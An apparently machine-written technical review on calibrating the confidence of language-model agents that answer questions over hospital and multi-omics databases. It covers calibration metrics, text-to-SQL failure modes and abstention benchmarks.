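# Calibrated confidence in language-model agents that work with structured biomedical data

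## Agents, medical tables and the meaning of calibrated confidence

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps. It issues a database query or a piece of code, reads the result, and continues until it gives a final answer. Researchers now build such agents for hospital records and tables of molecular measurements, so that clinicians and biologists can ask questions in ordinary language without knowing SQL, the query language that most of these databases accept. Translating a question into an SQL query is called text-to-SQL.

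These agents state an incorrect laboratory value or patient count as fluently as a correct one, and Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, point out that clinicians can rarely audit the SQL behind it. Much research therefore tries to give each answer a confidence score, meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. This score can fail in two separate ways, which papers do not always distinguish.

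### Hospital databases and molecular tables

Structured biomedical data are health or molecular data stored under a fixed schema, which is a set of tables, their columns and the links between them. The most familiar example is a hospital database, such as MIMIC-IV, which holds deidentified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIMIC-IV covers about 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 stays in intensive care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tables fit together. Each patient has a `subject_id` number, and each hospitalization has a `hadm_id` number. The table `labevents` lists each blood result with a code for the test, and a second table, `d_labitems`, gives the meaning of the code. To protect patients,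 the curators shifted each person's dates by a different offset, so intervals within one patient's record are correct but calendar years are not.

Most experiments on confidence use the older MIMIC-III, from the same hospital, or the eICU database. eICU covers 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Its layout differs from MIMIC's in that nearly every table links through a stay number to one central patient table, so a query that works on one database will usually fail on the other.

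The questions mostly come from *EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark on both databases. Its creators polled staff at a university hospital and turned the replies of 222 valid respondents, including physicians, nurses and insurance reviewers, into 230 question templates. Many involve time ("on the last ICU visit", "since 2104"), and 56 are unanswerable, meaning that no query on the database can produce the answer. One example is a question about the date of a patient's next hospital visit, which the schema does not record. The right response to such questions is abstention, or declining to answer.

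The public cancer database MLOmics (Yang, Kotoge and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,314 patient samples across 32 cancer types. It is "multi-omics" because it combines several kinds of large-scale molecular measurement on the same samples: messenger RNA, microRNA, DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA) and the number of copies of each gene. In a typical file, each row is a gene, each column is a patient's sample, and each cell is a measured level. Survival records are in a separate file. No cell records whether a gene's activity is associated with shorter survival, so an agent has to match samples across files, choose a statistical comparison and run it.

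### One run of an agent

A run is one attempt at a task, from question to final answer. In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) give their agent four actions: fetch the structure of a table, execute an SQL query, run Python code on the results, and commit to a final text, which ends the run. The agent can make at most six tool calls before it commits. M3, a system for MIMIC-IV by Al Attrach and colleagues, gives its language model similar tools for discovering the schema, inspecting tables and executing queries.

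Take an invented question for MIMIC-IV: what was this patient's last potassium value during the current admission?

1. The agent reads the schema and finds that `labevents` lists tests by code.
2. It searches `d_labitems` for "potassium" and gets two codes, one for ordinary blood chemistry and one for blood-gas samples. It picks the first.
3. It requests the newest value for the patient's `subject_id` and gets 4.1.
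4. The date on that row is earlier than the current admission. The agent adds a condition on `hadm_id`, widens the query to both codes, and gets 3.2.
5. It commits to 3.2.

A second run on the same question might skip the check in step 4 and report 4.1 in the same words as the first run. No error message would appear, since both queries are valid SQL. A useful confidence estimate has to give the two runs different scores, or at least score this question lower than one on which every run agrees.

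With multi-omics data, the final answer is often a summary containing several claims, some right and some wrong. Stoisser and colleagues grade such a summary by the share of its claims that a language-model judge finds correct. This makes correctness a matter of degree, which limits the choice of measures below.

### Calibration and discrimination

The model can write out its confidence number when asked (stated confidence), or software can compute the number from the probabilities the model gives to its own words, from disagreement between repeated runs, or with a separate classifier that reads the transcript of the run. The same tests apply however the number is produced.

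Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Write $c$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p.$$

Of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its absolute level.

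Suppose an agent answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it gives every answer 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a nurse decide which four answers to recheck. If it gives 95% to the six right answers and 85% to the four wrong ones, it has perfect discrimination, but anyone who takes the 85% at face value will be badly misled. In a more realistic good case, the agent gives 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. It is calibrated, and its confidence helps somewhat in locating the errors.

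An agent's calibration depends on the questions it is asked. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would be nearly calibrated in the M3 test, where Al Attrach and colleagues found 94 of 100 answers correct with Claude Sonnet 4 and 93 with the small open model gpt-oss-20B. It would be 36 points overconfident on the MIMIC-III questions used by Song, Ward and colleagues, where 54% of the answers delivered by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were correct. The two tests differ in model, database, grading and the presence of unanswerable questions, so they do not show which agent is better, but they do show that a confidence figure from one setting is little guide to accuracy in another until someone checks it there.

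### Five measures and what each one misses

For $n$ answers with confidences $c_i$ and outcomes $Y_i$, the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. An agent that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time therefore gets a perfect ECE of 0. ECE also varies with the choice of bins and the sample size.

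The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and only honest probabilities minimize it on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an old decomposition of the score into three terms: one for calibration, one that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and one that depends only on overall accuracy. A single Brier score does not show which term caused a bad result. In the ten-answer example, the agent with perfect ranking scores 0.29 and the agent with 60% on everything scores 0.24. The second agent scores better, although its confidences are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones and a simple relabelling of the first agent's confidences would give that agent a perfect score.

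AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j \mid Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j \mid Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0).$$

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC misses the level of confidence: halve every number and it stays the same.

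The risk-coverage curve describes a system that answers only when confidence reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Coverage is the share of questions that it still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\gamma)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\gamma],\qquad \mathrm{risk}(\gamma)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\gamma](1-Y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[c_i\ge\gamma]}.$$

Varying $\gamma$ traces the curve. It is the closest of the five to a practical decision, but it leaves out what is lost when an agent declines, including the work already done if it stops halfway. It also depends only on the order of the confidences.

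The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a similar curve. It drops the most uncertain answers first, tracks the average quality of the rest, and compares the area under that curve with random dropping and with an ideal order that removes the worst answers first:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}.$$

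PRR is 0 for a random rejection order and 1 for the ideal order. A negative value means that uncertainty is higher for the accurate answers than for the errors. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) calls this case "perverse". PRR, unlike AUROC, works for graded quality, such as the share of correct claims in a summary. Neither metric measures calibration. PRR also doesn't show how good the answers were to begin with, because the random and ideal curves start from the same average quality.

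| Confidence on ten answers, six correct | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR | Error rate at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 40% |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 40% |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 20% |

PRR values from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same conventions. The 0.45 in the last row assumes that rejection runs from none of the answers to all of them, as in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). *ReDAct* (2026) and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stop at half, the latter on the grounds that rejecting more is rarely practical. For a large set of answers in the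 same proportions, stopping at half gives 0.36. The original version by Malinin and Gales replaces rejected answers with correct ones, which gives 0.42.

In the main study on multi-omics data, Stoisser and colleagues report better calibration in their abstract, but the evidence on their uncertainty estimates is a PRR of 0.45 on MLOmics and 0.47 on a proprietary dataset. Those figures show moderately good ranking, which does not establish calibration. The underlying score is also not a probability. It multiplies perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model's own wording was) by a measure of disagreement between samples, so a value of 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance of error.

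Song, Ward and colleagues measured both calibration and discrimination on MIMIC-III. They trained a classifier to read an agent's transcript and predict whether its answer was correct. The raw scores had an ECE of 0.25. For GPT-4o-mini, 44% of the answers used for tuning scored between 0.9 and 1.0, but only 71% of those were right. The researchers then corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which maps each score to an observed accuracy. On questions outside the tuning data, the corrected scores had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.07. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores but cannot reverse their order, so it barely changed discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.76 for GPT-4o. Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination if there are enough labelled answers from the same setting, because better discrimination requires new information about which answers are wrong.

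### Uncertainty that searching can reduce

Some uncertainty goes away when the agent learns more, and some does not. The technical terms are epistemic uncertainty for the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty for noise or ambiguity in the task itself. In the standard formula, $\theta$ ranges over the models that fit the training data, $H$ is entropy (the spread of a probability distribution) and $I$ is mutual information:

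$$H\bigl(\mathbb E_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\bigr)=\mathbb E_\theta\bigl[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\bigr]+I(y;\theta\mid x).$$

If every plausible model gives an answer even odds, all the uncertainty is in the first term on the right, the irreducible one. It is all in the second term if each model is certain but they contradict one another. A deployed language model is a single $\theta$, so the second term is zero. Lin and colleagues note that the formula would then count missing knowledge as noise, so practical methods use substitutes for the range of models.

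Errors in the M3 test illustrate both kinds. One question concerned diagnoses that followed a recorded body mass index of 35.0 to 35.9. The open model used a general obesity code, although one more query would have found the database's code for exactly that range. Another question asked how many days had passed since a patient's last stay in the discharge lounge. The reference answer counted from the patient's entry, while both models counted from the exit. The wording allows either, so only the person who asked can settle which was meant, however much a model searches.

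MIMIC-IV records no deaths later than one year after a patient's last discharge, so no query can calculate five-year survival. The best an agent can do is recognize this early and decline to answer.

Ambiguity in the request calls for a clarifying question, whereas a missing fact calls for another search or for handing over to someone else. A single confidence of 55% does not show which is needed. The distinction is also somewhat less clear for agents because, as Lin and colleagues observe, they can sometimes reduce apparent noise by repeating a query to an unreliable tool or checking a second source.

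### A looked-up fact and a patient's prognosis

Medical databases contain probabilities that are easy to confuse with an agent's confidence. For many patients, eICU stores the risk of death that the APACHE IV scoring system computes from the first 24 hours in intensive care. Suppose an agent retrieves a stored risk of 12% and is 97% confident in its answer. The 97% is the agent's confidence that the record contains 12%, while the 12% is the patient's estimated risk of death. The agent's confidence can be tested by comparing its answers with the database, but testing the stored risks requires following patients to see whether they die.

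A correct lookup also does not guarantee a true statement about the patient. The medication table in eICU lists orders, and Pollard and colleagues caution that staff usually gave the drug ordered, but that this is not certain. An agent that reports an order as a treatment can match the reference query and still be wrong about whether the patient received the drug.

Stoisser and colleagues graded their agent's claims and also had it predict survival times for new patients from its own summaries. Training raised the concordance index from 0.32 to as much as 0.64. This index measures how well predicted survival times agree with the real ones, and 0.5 is chance. The result is fairly modest evidence about prognosis, and it doesn't show whether to trust the agent's confidence in any particular claim.

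### Uncertainty as a control signal

For most of their history in this field, uncertainty estimates only accompanied finished answers. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) traces a shift towards using them as control signals, which change what the agent does in training or in use. In the simplest version, used in *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (Song, Jeong and Sung, 2025), the agent produces an answer and a confidence $C$, and delivers the answer only if $C$ reaches a preset threshold. Other versions use confidence to decide when to make a further query, ask the user a question or hand over to a person, or add it to the reward during training.

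These uses require different things of the confidence estimate. An agent picking the best of five draft summaries needs only a good ranking. A rule such as "answer only above 90%" also requires calibration, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. An agent choosing between querying another table and asking the user what they meant needs to know where the uncertainty comes from, which neither ranking nor calibration shows.

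## How a database query that runs can produce an unsupported answer

A database rejects a query that breaks the grammar of SQL or names a column that does not exist, but it cannot check whether a valid query fits the question. *TAHOE* (2026) sorts text-to-SQL failures into syntax errors, which the database reports, and semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Finding a semantic error takes a reference answer or a person who checks the logic. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* that "nothing in the result of a wrong query marks it as wrong".

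Even a reference answer is an imperfect test, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table on one database. Liu and colleagues measured this on Spider, a benchmark of non-medical databases. They altered correct queries in ways that changed the result on at least one of several test databases. About 7% of the altered queries still returned the expected result on the database supplied with the benchmark. The medical benchmarks below mostly compare results on a single database, so some of the answers they count as correct probably came from faulty queries.

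### Valid queries that answer the wrong question

The simplest failure is counting the wrong thing. Lee, Chay and Choi (2025), in *SCARE*, give the example of a question about how many people were admitted to the hospital, for which a language model wrote:

```sql
SELECT count(subject_id) FROM admissions
```

The `admissions` table has one row per hospitalization, so a query that counts rows counts a person with three admissions three times. The query should use `count(DISTINCT subject_id)` instead. On the full MIMIC-IV, counting rows would return a total far above the number of people in the database. A sanity check would catch that, but most counting errors are less obvious. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of about 52,000 tasks on MIMIC-IV, describes an agent that had to list the five diagnoses shared by the most patients with a certain laboratory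 test. The agent counted joined rows instead of patients, so repeated tests inflated the totals. Three of the five diagnosis codes it returned were wrong, but all five looked plausible.

Time windows go wrong in a similar way. Another EHR-Complex question concerned the insurance of patients who had a certain diagnosis in one admission and a certain test in a later one. The agent added a condition of its own:

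```sql
AND DATE_DIFF('day', ia.index_dischtime, a.admittime) <= 30
```

The question set no 30-day limit, but the agent assumed that "subsequent admission" meant a quick readmission. It reported two patients on Medicaid and one with private insurance, whereas the correct counts were six on Medicare, six on Medicaid and two with private insurance. In a third task, the question was about patients whose first hospitalization met two conditions. The agent instead used each patient's first hospitalization that met them, which could be the patient's fifth, and got 771 patients instead of 250.

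Medical codes cause many errors too. For a question about ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents, an agent looked up the codes and found entries in both the older ICD-9 system and the newer ICD-10. It then filtered on three codes from ICD-10 only:

```sql
WHERE icd_code IN ('K560', 'K563', 'K567') AND icd_version = 10
```

This excluded every patient whose record has the older code for paralytic ileus, which the agent had just seen.

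Some questions are too vague for any query. SCARE includes the one-word question "Sodium?", for which verification models approved this:

```sql
SELECT label FROM d_labitems WHERE label = 'Sodium'
```

The result is the word "Sodium". A user would notice that this is useless, so cases where each reading gives a sensible number are more dangerous. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, use the question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" "Over 18" could refer to age at diagnosis or current age, and the two counts may differ a lot.

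A missing column ought to be the easy case, since a query that names it fails. But a model can avoid the error by substituting a column that does exist. The databases in SCARE hold no home addresses, and a request for a patient's address produced:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT admission_location AS address
FROM admissions WHERE subject_id = 1001
```

The column `admission_location` records where the patient came from, with values such as "EMERGENCY ROOM", but the query relabels it as an address. Automatically repairing failed queries may make such substitutions more common. Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, tested a language model on OncoMX, a database of cancer biomarkers, gene expression and mutations. When a query failed, their software passed the error message back to the model, which had up to three attempts to correct the query. This removed the database errors, but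 the number of wrong results rose.

Finally, the records may contradict the premise of the question. Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-RobustGym*, give the example of a request for the first insulin dose after a patient's blood potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. The records contain a dose of 10 units at 09:00, a first potassium result above 6.0 at 10:00, and no insulin after that. An agent that ignores the order of events might run something like this simplified query, with invented names:

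```sql
SELECT dose FROM insulin_given
WHERE hadm_id = 1001 ORDER BY given_at LIMIT 1
```

The query returns 10 units, a dose that the right patient did receive, but before the event in question. The supported answer is that the records contain no dose for the relevant period.

How common each type of failure is depends on the model. In EHR-Complex, Qiao and colleagues classified 3,814 failed runs from two models. For Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from 2026, the most common failure was misunderstanding the clinical request (38%), followed by using wrong medical codes (29%). For GPT-4.1, from 2025, the most common failure was faulty query logic (41%), followed by wrong codes (32%). Another language model assigned most of these labels, so the shares are approximate.

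Kimi-K2.5 scored 85% on questions about one patient but only 40% on questions about groups of patients, and GPT-4.1 fell from 69% to 25%. A small error in a query condition changes who is in the group, and the error isn't visible in the final count or average. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the study, at 65%. Four newer configurations (GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) all failed on 954 of the 3,915 test questions. Reviewers checked 500 of those and judged 95% of them valid, so faulty questions explain few of the failures.

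### Keeping correct queries and catching bad questions

One defence is to check each query before the user sees its result. SCARE tests this with 4,200 cases from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Each case pairs a question with a candidate query from one of seven text-to-SQL models, and the checker must keep a correct query, fix a wrong one, or flag the question as ambiguous or as unanswerable. Each of these four actions is right for a quarter of the cases.

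Lee and colleagues compared seven methods. The single-pass method makes the whole decision in one step. The two-stage method first classifies the question, and looks at the query only if the question seems answerable. Two others extend the single-pass method, one with a verifier that can trigger a retry and the other with rounds of self-criticism. The last three are the single-pass method and its two extensions, each given the classifier's verdict and reasoning. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of bad questions that the method flagged.

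| Method | Correct queries kept | Wrong queries fixed | F1, ambiguous | F1, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 97.9% | 49.6% | 46.0% | 76.8% |
| Two-stage | 80.4% | 42.5% | 48.4% | 71.6% |
| Single pass + verifier | 98.1% | 52.1% | 47.5% | 77.8% |
| Self-criticism | 97.2% | 51.4% | 48.1% | 77.7% |
| Single pass + classifier | 95.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 80.6% |
| Single pass + verifier + classifier | 95.9% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 80.8% |
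| Self-criticism + classifier | 97.8% | 53.0% | 47.9% | 77.6% |

The single-pass method left nearly all correct queries alone, but it flagged only 32% of ambiguous questions. The two-stage method caught 93% of unanswerable questions, against 71% for the single pass, but lost about a fifth of the correct queries. The number of correct queries lost depends on the mix of questions, and SCARE's equal groups, though useful for diagnosis, do not represent what hospital staff type. If 900 of 1,000 questions came with a correct query, the two-stage method would lose about 176 of those queries and the single-pass method about 19.

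The 54% F1 ceiling for ambiguous questions also depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini, the best F1 for these questions was 76.5%, but that method kept only 88.8% of correct queries. Combining self-criticism with the classifier kept 93.2% and reached an F1 of 75.8%. The trade-off is milder with the stronger model but remains.

Some unanswerable questions are also harder to recognize than others. Saxer and colleagues wrote 80 unanswerable questions for the OncoMX database, ten in each of eight categories, and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. With written rules on when to decline, the model rejected 37% of them. Adding worked examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to nearly 80%, without reducing accuracy on a separate set of answerable questions.

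Detection of unanswerable questions was nearly perfect when the question was outside the database's subject or asked about a missing column, such as the 3D structure of a protein. Detection fell to 50% when the column existed but the value did not, as in a request for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", because the model's prompt lists the columns but not their values. Detection was lowest, at 30%, when several columns could fit, as in "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" The model tended to choose one suitable column without considering the others. These figures are rough because each category had ten questions, and they may overstate the method's performance because the unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80 questions.

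SCARE shows a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every method recognized at least 94% of small talk but no more than a third of the questions with an undefined word such as "enough".

### Evidence that is missing from the records

A question can fit the schema and still have no supported answer for a particular patient. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) distinguishes whether the schema allows an answer, whether information is missing, and what remains uncertain after weighing all the available evidence. EHR-RobustGym tests the case of missing information with 5,486 pairs of questions on MIMIC-IV. Both questions in a pair use the same database, but one has a supported answer and the other differs in a single condition that removes the support. This design penalizes both refusing every question and answering every question.

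Qiao and colleagues divide the missing evidence into three kinds, and illustrate each with a mistake by GPT-5.4:

- At the record level, the patient, admission or event is absent. One question concerned the second time that a patient had a certain heart test. The records listed the test once, as the second of four procedures, and GPT-5.4 gave the date of that entry.
- At the value level, the record exists but a field is empty or contradicts the question. A patient's second insulin entry was marked as not given. GPT-5.4 skipped it and reported the dose from the third entry.
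- At the query level, all the records and values exist but no combination meets the conditions, as in the insulin and potassium example. In another case, the question assumed that a patient had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in the first hospitalization. GPT-5.4 noted that the diagnosis appeared only in the second, and then reported a potassium value from the second anyway.

To succeed on an unsupported question, the agent must return NULL, the database marker for "no value", and its queries must have retrieved evidence that a condition is not met. GPT-5.2 judges the evidence. A failed query or an empty result from a search in the wrong place does not count as evidence.

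Average success across seven models fell from 62.2% on supported questions to 37.9% on unsupported ones. The last two columns are derived from the published results for each kind of missing evidence.

| Model | Supported questions | Unsupported questions | Returned NULL on unsupported | Share of those NULLs justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 62% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 37% | 99% |
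| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 64% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 29% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 46% |

Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equal on supported questions but 21 points apart on unsupported ones, so accuracy on supported questions does not predict performance on unsupported ones well. GPT-4.1 abstained most often and would have ranked first on a test that rewarded every abstention, but about two thirds of its abstentions lacked adequate evidence. Query-level gaps were the hardest for all seven models. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43% of them, compared with 58% of record-level gaps and 66% of value-level gaps.

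Part of the test instead measures whether a model follows a reporting rule. For questions about groups, the instructions forbid reporting any result based on fewer than five patients or other units. Of the 1,008 unsupported test questions, 260 depend on this rule, and GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 21.5% of those. The rule doesn't explain the overall drop, because the average also falls, from 76.8% to 49.5%, on questions about a single patient, where the rule doesn't apply.

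The table is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes that agents make than about how often the latest ones make them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from the first half of 2026 and are no longer the newest models. Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Progress has been quick, with success on unsupported questions nearly doubling between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Qiao and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 to produce training examples, but published no scores for them.

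### Small gains from prompting, large gains from training

Qiao and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to check for supporting evidence before answering, but it made little difference. Success on unsupported questions rose by 6.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell by half a point for GPT-5.4.

Training had a much larger effect. The researchers first trained small open models to imitate 1,000 successful runs by stronger models. About half of those runs ended in a justified abstention. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which each model made eight attempts at each new question and earned a reward for a correct answer or a justified abstention.

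| Qwen3-14B | Supported questions | Unsupported questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| After imitation | 42.4% | 34.7% |
| After reinforcement learning (PPO) | 70.4% | 62.6% |

The final model handles unsupported questions better than any untrained model in the earlier table, although GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still do better on supported ones. It did about as well on question types that the researchers kept out of training (63.7%) as on familiar types (61.5%). However, all these questions use one hospital's database, and the judge that supplied the training reward also graded the test. Transfer to other benchmarks was uneven. A version trained with a related algorithm improved from 35.4% to 51.2% on TREQS, an older set of hospital questions, but only from 6.8% to 9.0% on a sample of EHR-Complex.

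Success depended heavily on the mix of training examples. The researchers trained three copies of the smaller Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples each. The copy that saw only supported questions succeeded on 35.4% of supported questions and 1.1% of unsupported ones. The copy that saw only unsupported questions succeeded on 0% of supported questions and 51.8% of unsupported ones, so it had apparently learned to abstain every time. The copy that saw an even mix succeeded on 30.1% and 29.4%, respectively. Later training on pairs of good and bad runs raised Llama 3.1 8B's success on unsupported questions from 31.8% to 45.2%, but cut it on supported ones from 52.5% to 25.3%.

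### Traces that an uncertainty estimate could use

Database errors are a poor warning sign, because a confidence estimate that relied on them would miss nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures in EHR-RobustGym. The model failed on 44.2% of the unsupported questions, and runs without any execution errors account for 42.4 of those 44.2 percentage points. It failed on 21.7% of the supported questions, and runs without execution errors account for 20.2 of those points.

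Other traces are more promising. The following table is inferred from examples in SCARE, EHR-Complex, EHR-RobustGym and the OncoMX study, none of which tested confidence scores.

| Failure | Possible trace | When the trace is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit of counting | A total above the number of patients; different totals across runs | Every run counts rows, and the total looks reasonable |
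| Wrong time window | Different date conditions across runs | The model always assumes the same window |
| Incomplete medical codes | The lookup returns codes that the final query omits | The agent never looks up the codes |
| Vague question | Different answers under different readings | The model always chooses the same reading |
| Missing column | An error message before the repair | The first query already uses a substitute column |
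| Contradicted premise | Retrieved dates or statuses conflict with the question | The agent never retrieves the conflicting record |

Comparing answers from repeated runs can reveal some errors, but it misses those that all the runs share. In EHR-RobustGym, GPT-5.4 succeeded in at least one of four runs on 82.4% of questions, and in all four on 44.5%. On about 38% of questions, therefore, some runs succeeded and others failed. Comparing their answers would often reveal a problem, but not always, because two runs can both return NULL when only one has found the evidence for it. On the remaining 18% or so, all four runs failed, and they may have agreed on the same wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had mixed results on 26% of questions and failed all four runs on 16%. Agents are inconsistent even without deliberate randomness in the choice of words. In EHR-Complex, strong models got about 62% of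 questions right in a single run, but fewer than 53% right in all four.

Agreement between runs is least informative when the question is ambiguous. If a model always takes "over 18" to mean current age, every run returns the same count. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi warn that identical answers to different readings create false confidence. Their method writes out several readings of the question and generates several answers to each. A quarter of the queries scored high on both ambiguity and instability within a reading, and these contained 51% of the errors. This helps decide which queries to review first, but about half of the errors were in the other queries.

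An empty result is also hard to interpret. MIMIC-IV stores diagnosis codes without the dot, so a search for `250.00` finds nothing even if many patients have the code `25000`. The agent would get the same empty table if no patient had the diagnosis. A confidence estimate can distinguish these cases only if it takes into account how the agent searched, for instance whether it looked up the code first.

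In some failures, the evidence is in the transcript but not in the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote that the first hospitalization had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, then answered from the second. The missing `DISTINCT` is also visible in the query, though the resulting number may look normal. For this reason, *SQLens* (2025), a system for detecting text-to-SQL errors, combines signals from the database with a language model that reads the question and query together. The database signals are better at finding structural errors and wrong values, while the language model is better at finding faulty logic.

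## What a model reports about its own certainty

A single run provides two estimates of a model's confidence: the confidence it states, and the probabilities it computed for its own words as it wrote them. Both require almost no extra computation, but they are usually too high and can fail to flag a wrong query that returned a plausible result.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Asking a model to state its confidence takes one more line in the prompt. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, told models to follow each answer with a confidence level from 0 to 100. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, sent each finished answer back to the model and asked for a confidence score. Either way,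 the model generates the number like any other text, and ordinary training doesn't tie it to a record of past errors. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, also point out that when a model writes "80%", it is unclear whether to trust the 80 or the probability that the model gave to writing it.

That second probability exists because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it could write next and then picks one. Software can record the chosen token's probability only if the provider exposes it. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in 2024 because their providers didn't.

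On a multiple-choice question, one token (the letter) carries the whole answer. A longer answer has many token probabilities, which the software must combine into one number. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compare ten ways of doing this. One of the most widely used is perplexity. For an input $x$ and an answer of $L$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)\Bigr).$$

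Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the tokens. It is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the wording becomes less expected.

The table shows two possible answers to the potassium question from the invented run described earlier, where the correct value was 3.2. The probabilities are also invented, and each number counts as one token for simplicity.

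| Answer | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Potassium was 4.1 mmol/L" (wrong) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.19 |
| "Latest potassium 3.2 mmol/L" (right) | 0.30, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.30 |

The wrong answer has the lower perplexity, so it looks more certain. The model gave the value in that answer only a 50% chance, but the predictable words around it lower the perplexity. The right answer has a higher perplexity because the sentence could begin in many ways and the model picked an unlikely one. Length makes the problem worse. If the wrong answer also contained fifteen routine tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, its perplexity would fall to 1.05.

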